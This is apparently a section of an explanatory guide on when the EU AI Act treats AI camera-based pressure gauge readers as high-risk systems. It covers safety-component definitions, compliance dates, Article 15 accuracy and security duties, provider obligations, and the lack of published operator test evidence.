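### When EU law treats a gauge reader as high-risk

The EU's AI Act is binding, but most of its demanding rules apply only to high-risk systems. A gauge reader is most likely to be high-risk if it is a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure endangers them. Systems used solely for convenience, automation or efficiency don't count unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

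The definition would therefore normally exclude a reader that collects pressures for a monthly maintenance chart, or one that reads household meters for billing. It probably covers a reader that warns operators of dangerous pressure, even if a relief valve would prevent an explosion, because the reader's purpose is still to reduce a risk.

The reader must be a safety component and also fit one of two categories. The first covers the management and operation of critical infrastructure, which the European Commission lists as critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introduction, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, gives systems for monitoring water pressure as an example. A reader at a chemical plant that supplies none of these services would probably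 not fall into this category.

The second category covers safety components of certain regulated products, and products that are themselves AI systems, if the product needs an independent assessment before sale. Pressure equipment is one of these product types. Machinery was on the same list until the 2026 amendments moved it, and the Commission must now write matching requirements into the separate machinery law.

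| Use of the gauge reader | Likely status | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in water, gas, heating or electricity supply | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of pressure equipment that needs independent assessment | High-risk | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component of machinery that needs independent assessment | High-risk, with most duties in machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |
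| Maintenance charts or billing, with no danger if it fails | Not high-risk on these grounds | No date |

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) interpret these rules. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary, the draft's high-risk examples include an AI system that acts as a pressure sensor in water pressure monitoring. A camera that reads a pressure gauge at a waterworks is very similar. The guidelines won't be binding even after the Commission adopts them, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Act has exceptions for systems in the first category that pose no significant risk of harm, but a provider that relies on one must document its reasons.

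A company that lawfully sells at least one unit of a product model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed, which could affect some municipal water suppliers.

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. Where appropriate, providers must guard against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err, which would include an adversarial sticker. The article sets no numerical limit, so a plant still has to calculate its own tolerable error. The 2026 amendments didn't change the article's wording, but they added a link to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for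 products with digital elements. A high-risk system that meets the conditions in that law counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but it still has to meet the accuracy and robustness requirements.

These duties fall mainly on the provider, which is usually the vendor. But a plant can become the provider if it buys a reader meant for maintenance charts and turns it into a safety component. The original vendor then has to give the plant technical documents and disclose known weaknesses, unless it clearly stated that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. A plant should check for that statement before it connects the reader to an alarm.

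Providers and the organisations that use their AI systems must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, even if the system isn't high-risk, though they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. For a system that reads gauges, training could include how to recognise a suspect reading and when to check the dial in person.

### Evidence of what operators do

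Official advice and legal duties don't show what happens in plants. BP and several Australian infrastructure organisations contributed to CISA's guidance, but the guidance doesn't describe their tests or how they protect their cameras. ISAGCA's article recommends using printed patterns in acceptance tests but doesn't name an operator that has done so.

A useful account from an operator would include how many high readings the testers used, how many the software missed, which alterations they tried, and what happened after the model or camera changed. It would also include how often staff compare stored pictures with the log. Without such accounts, a buyer can't assume that a gauge reader has passed an adversarial test just because it is in use elsewhere.
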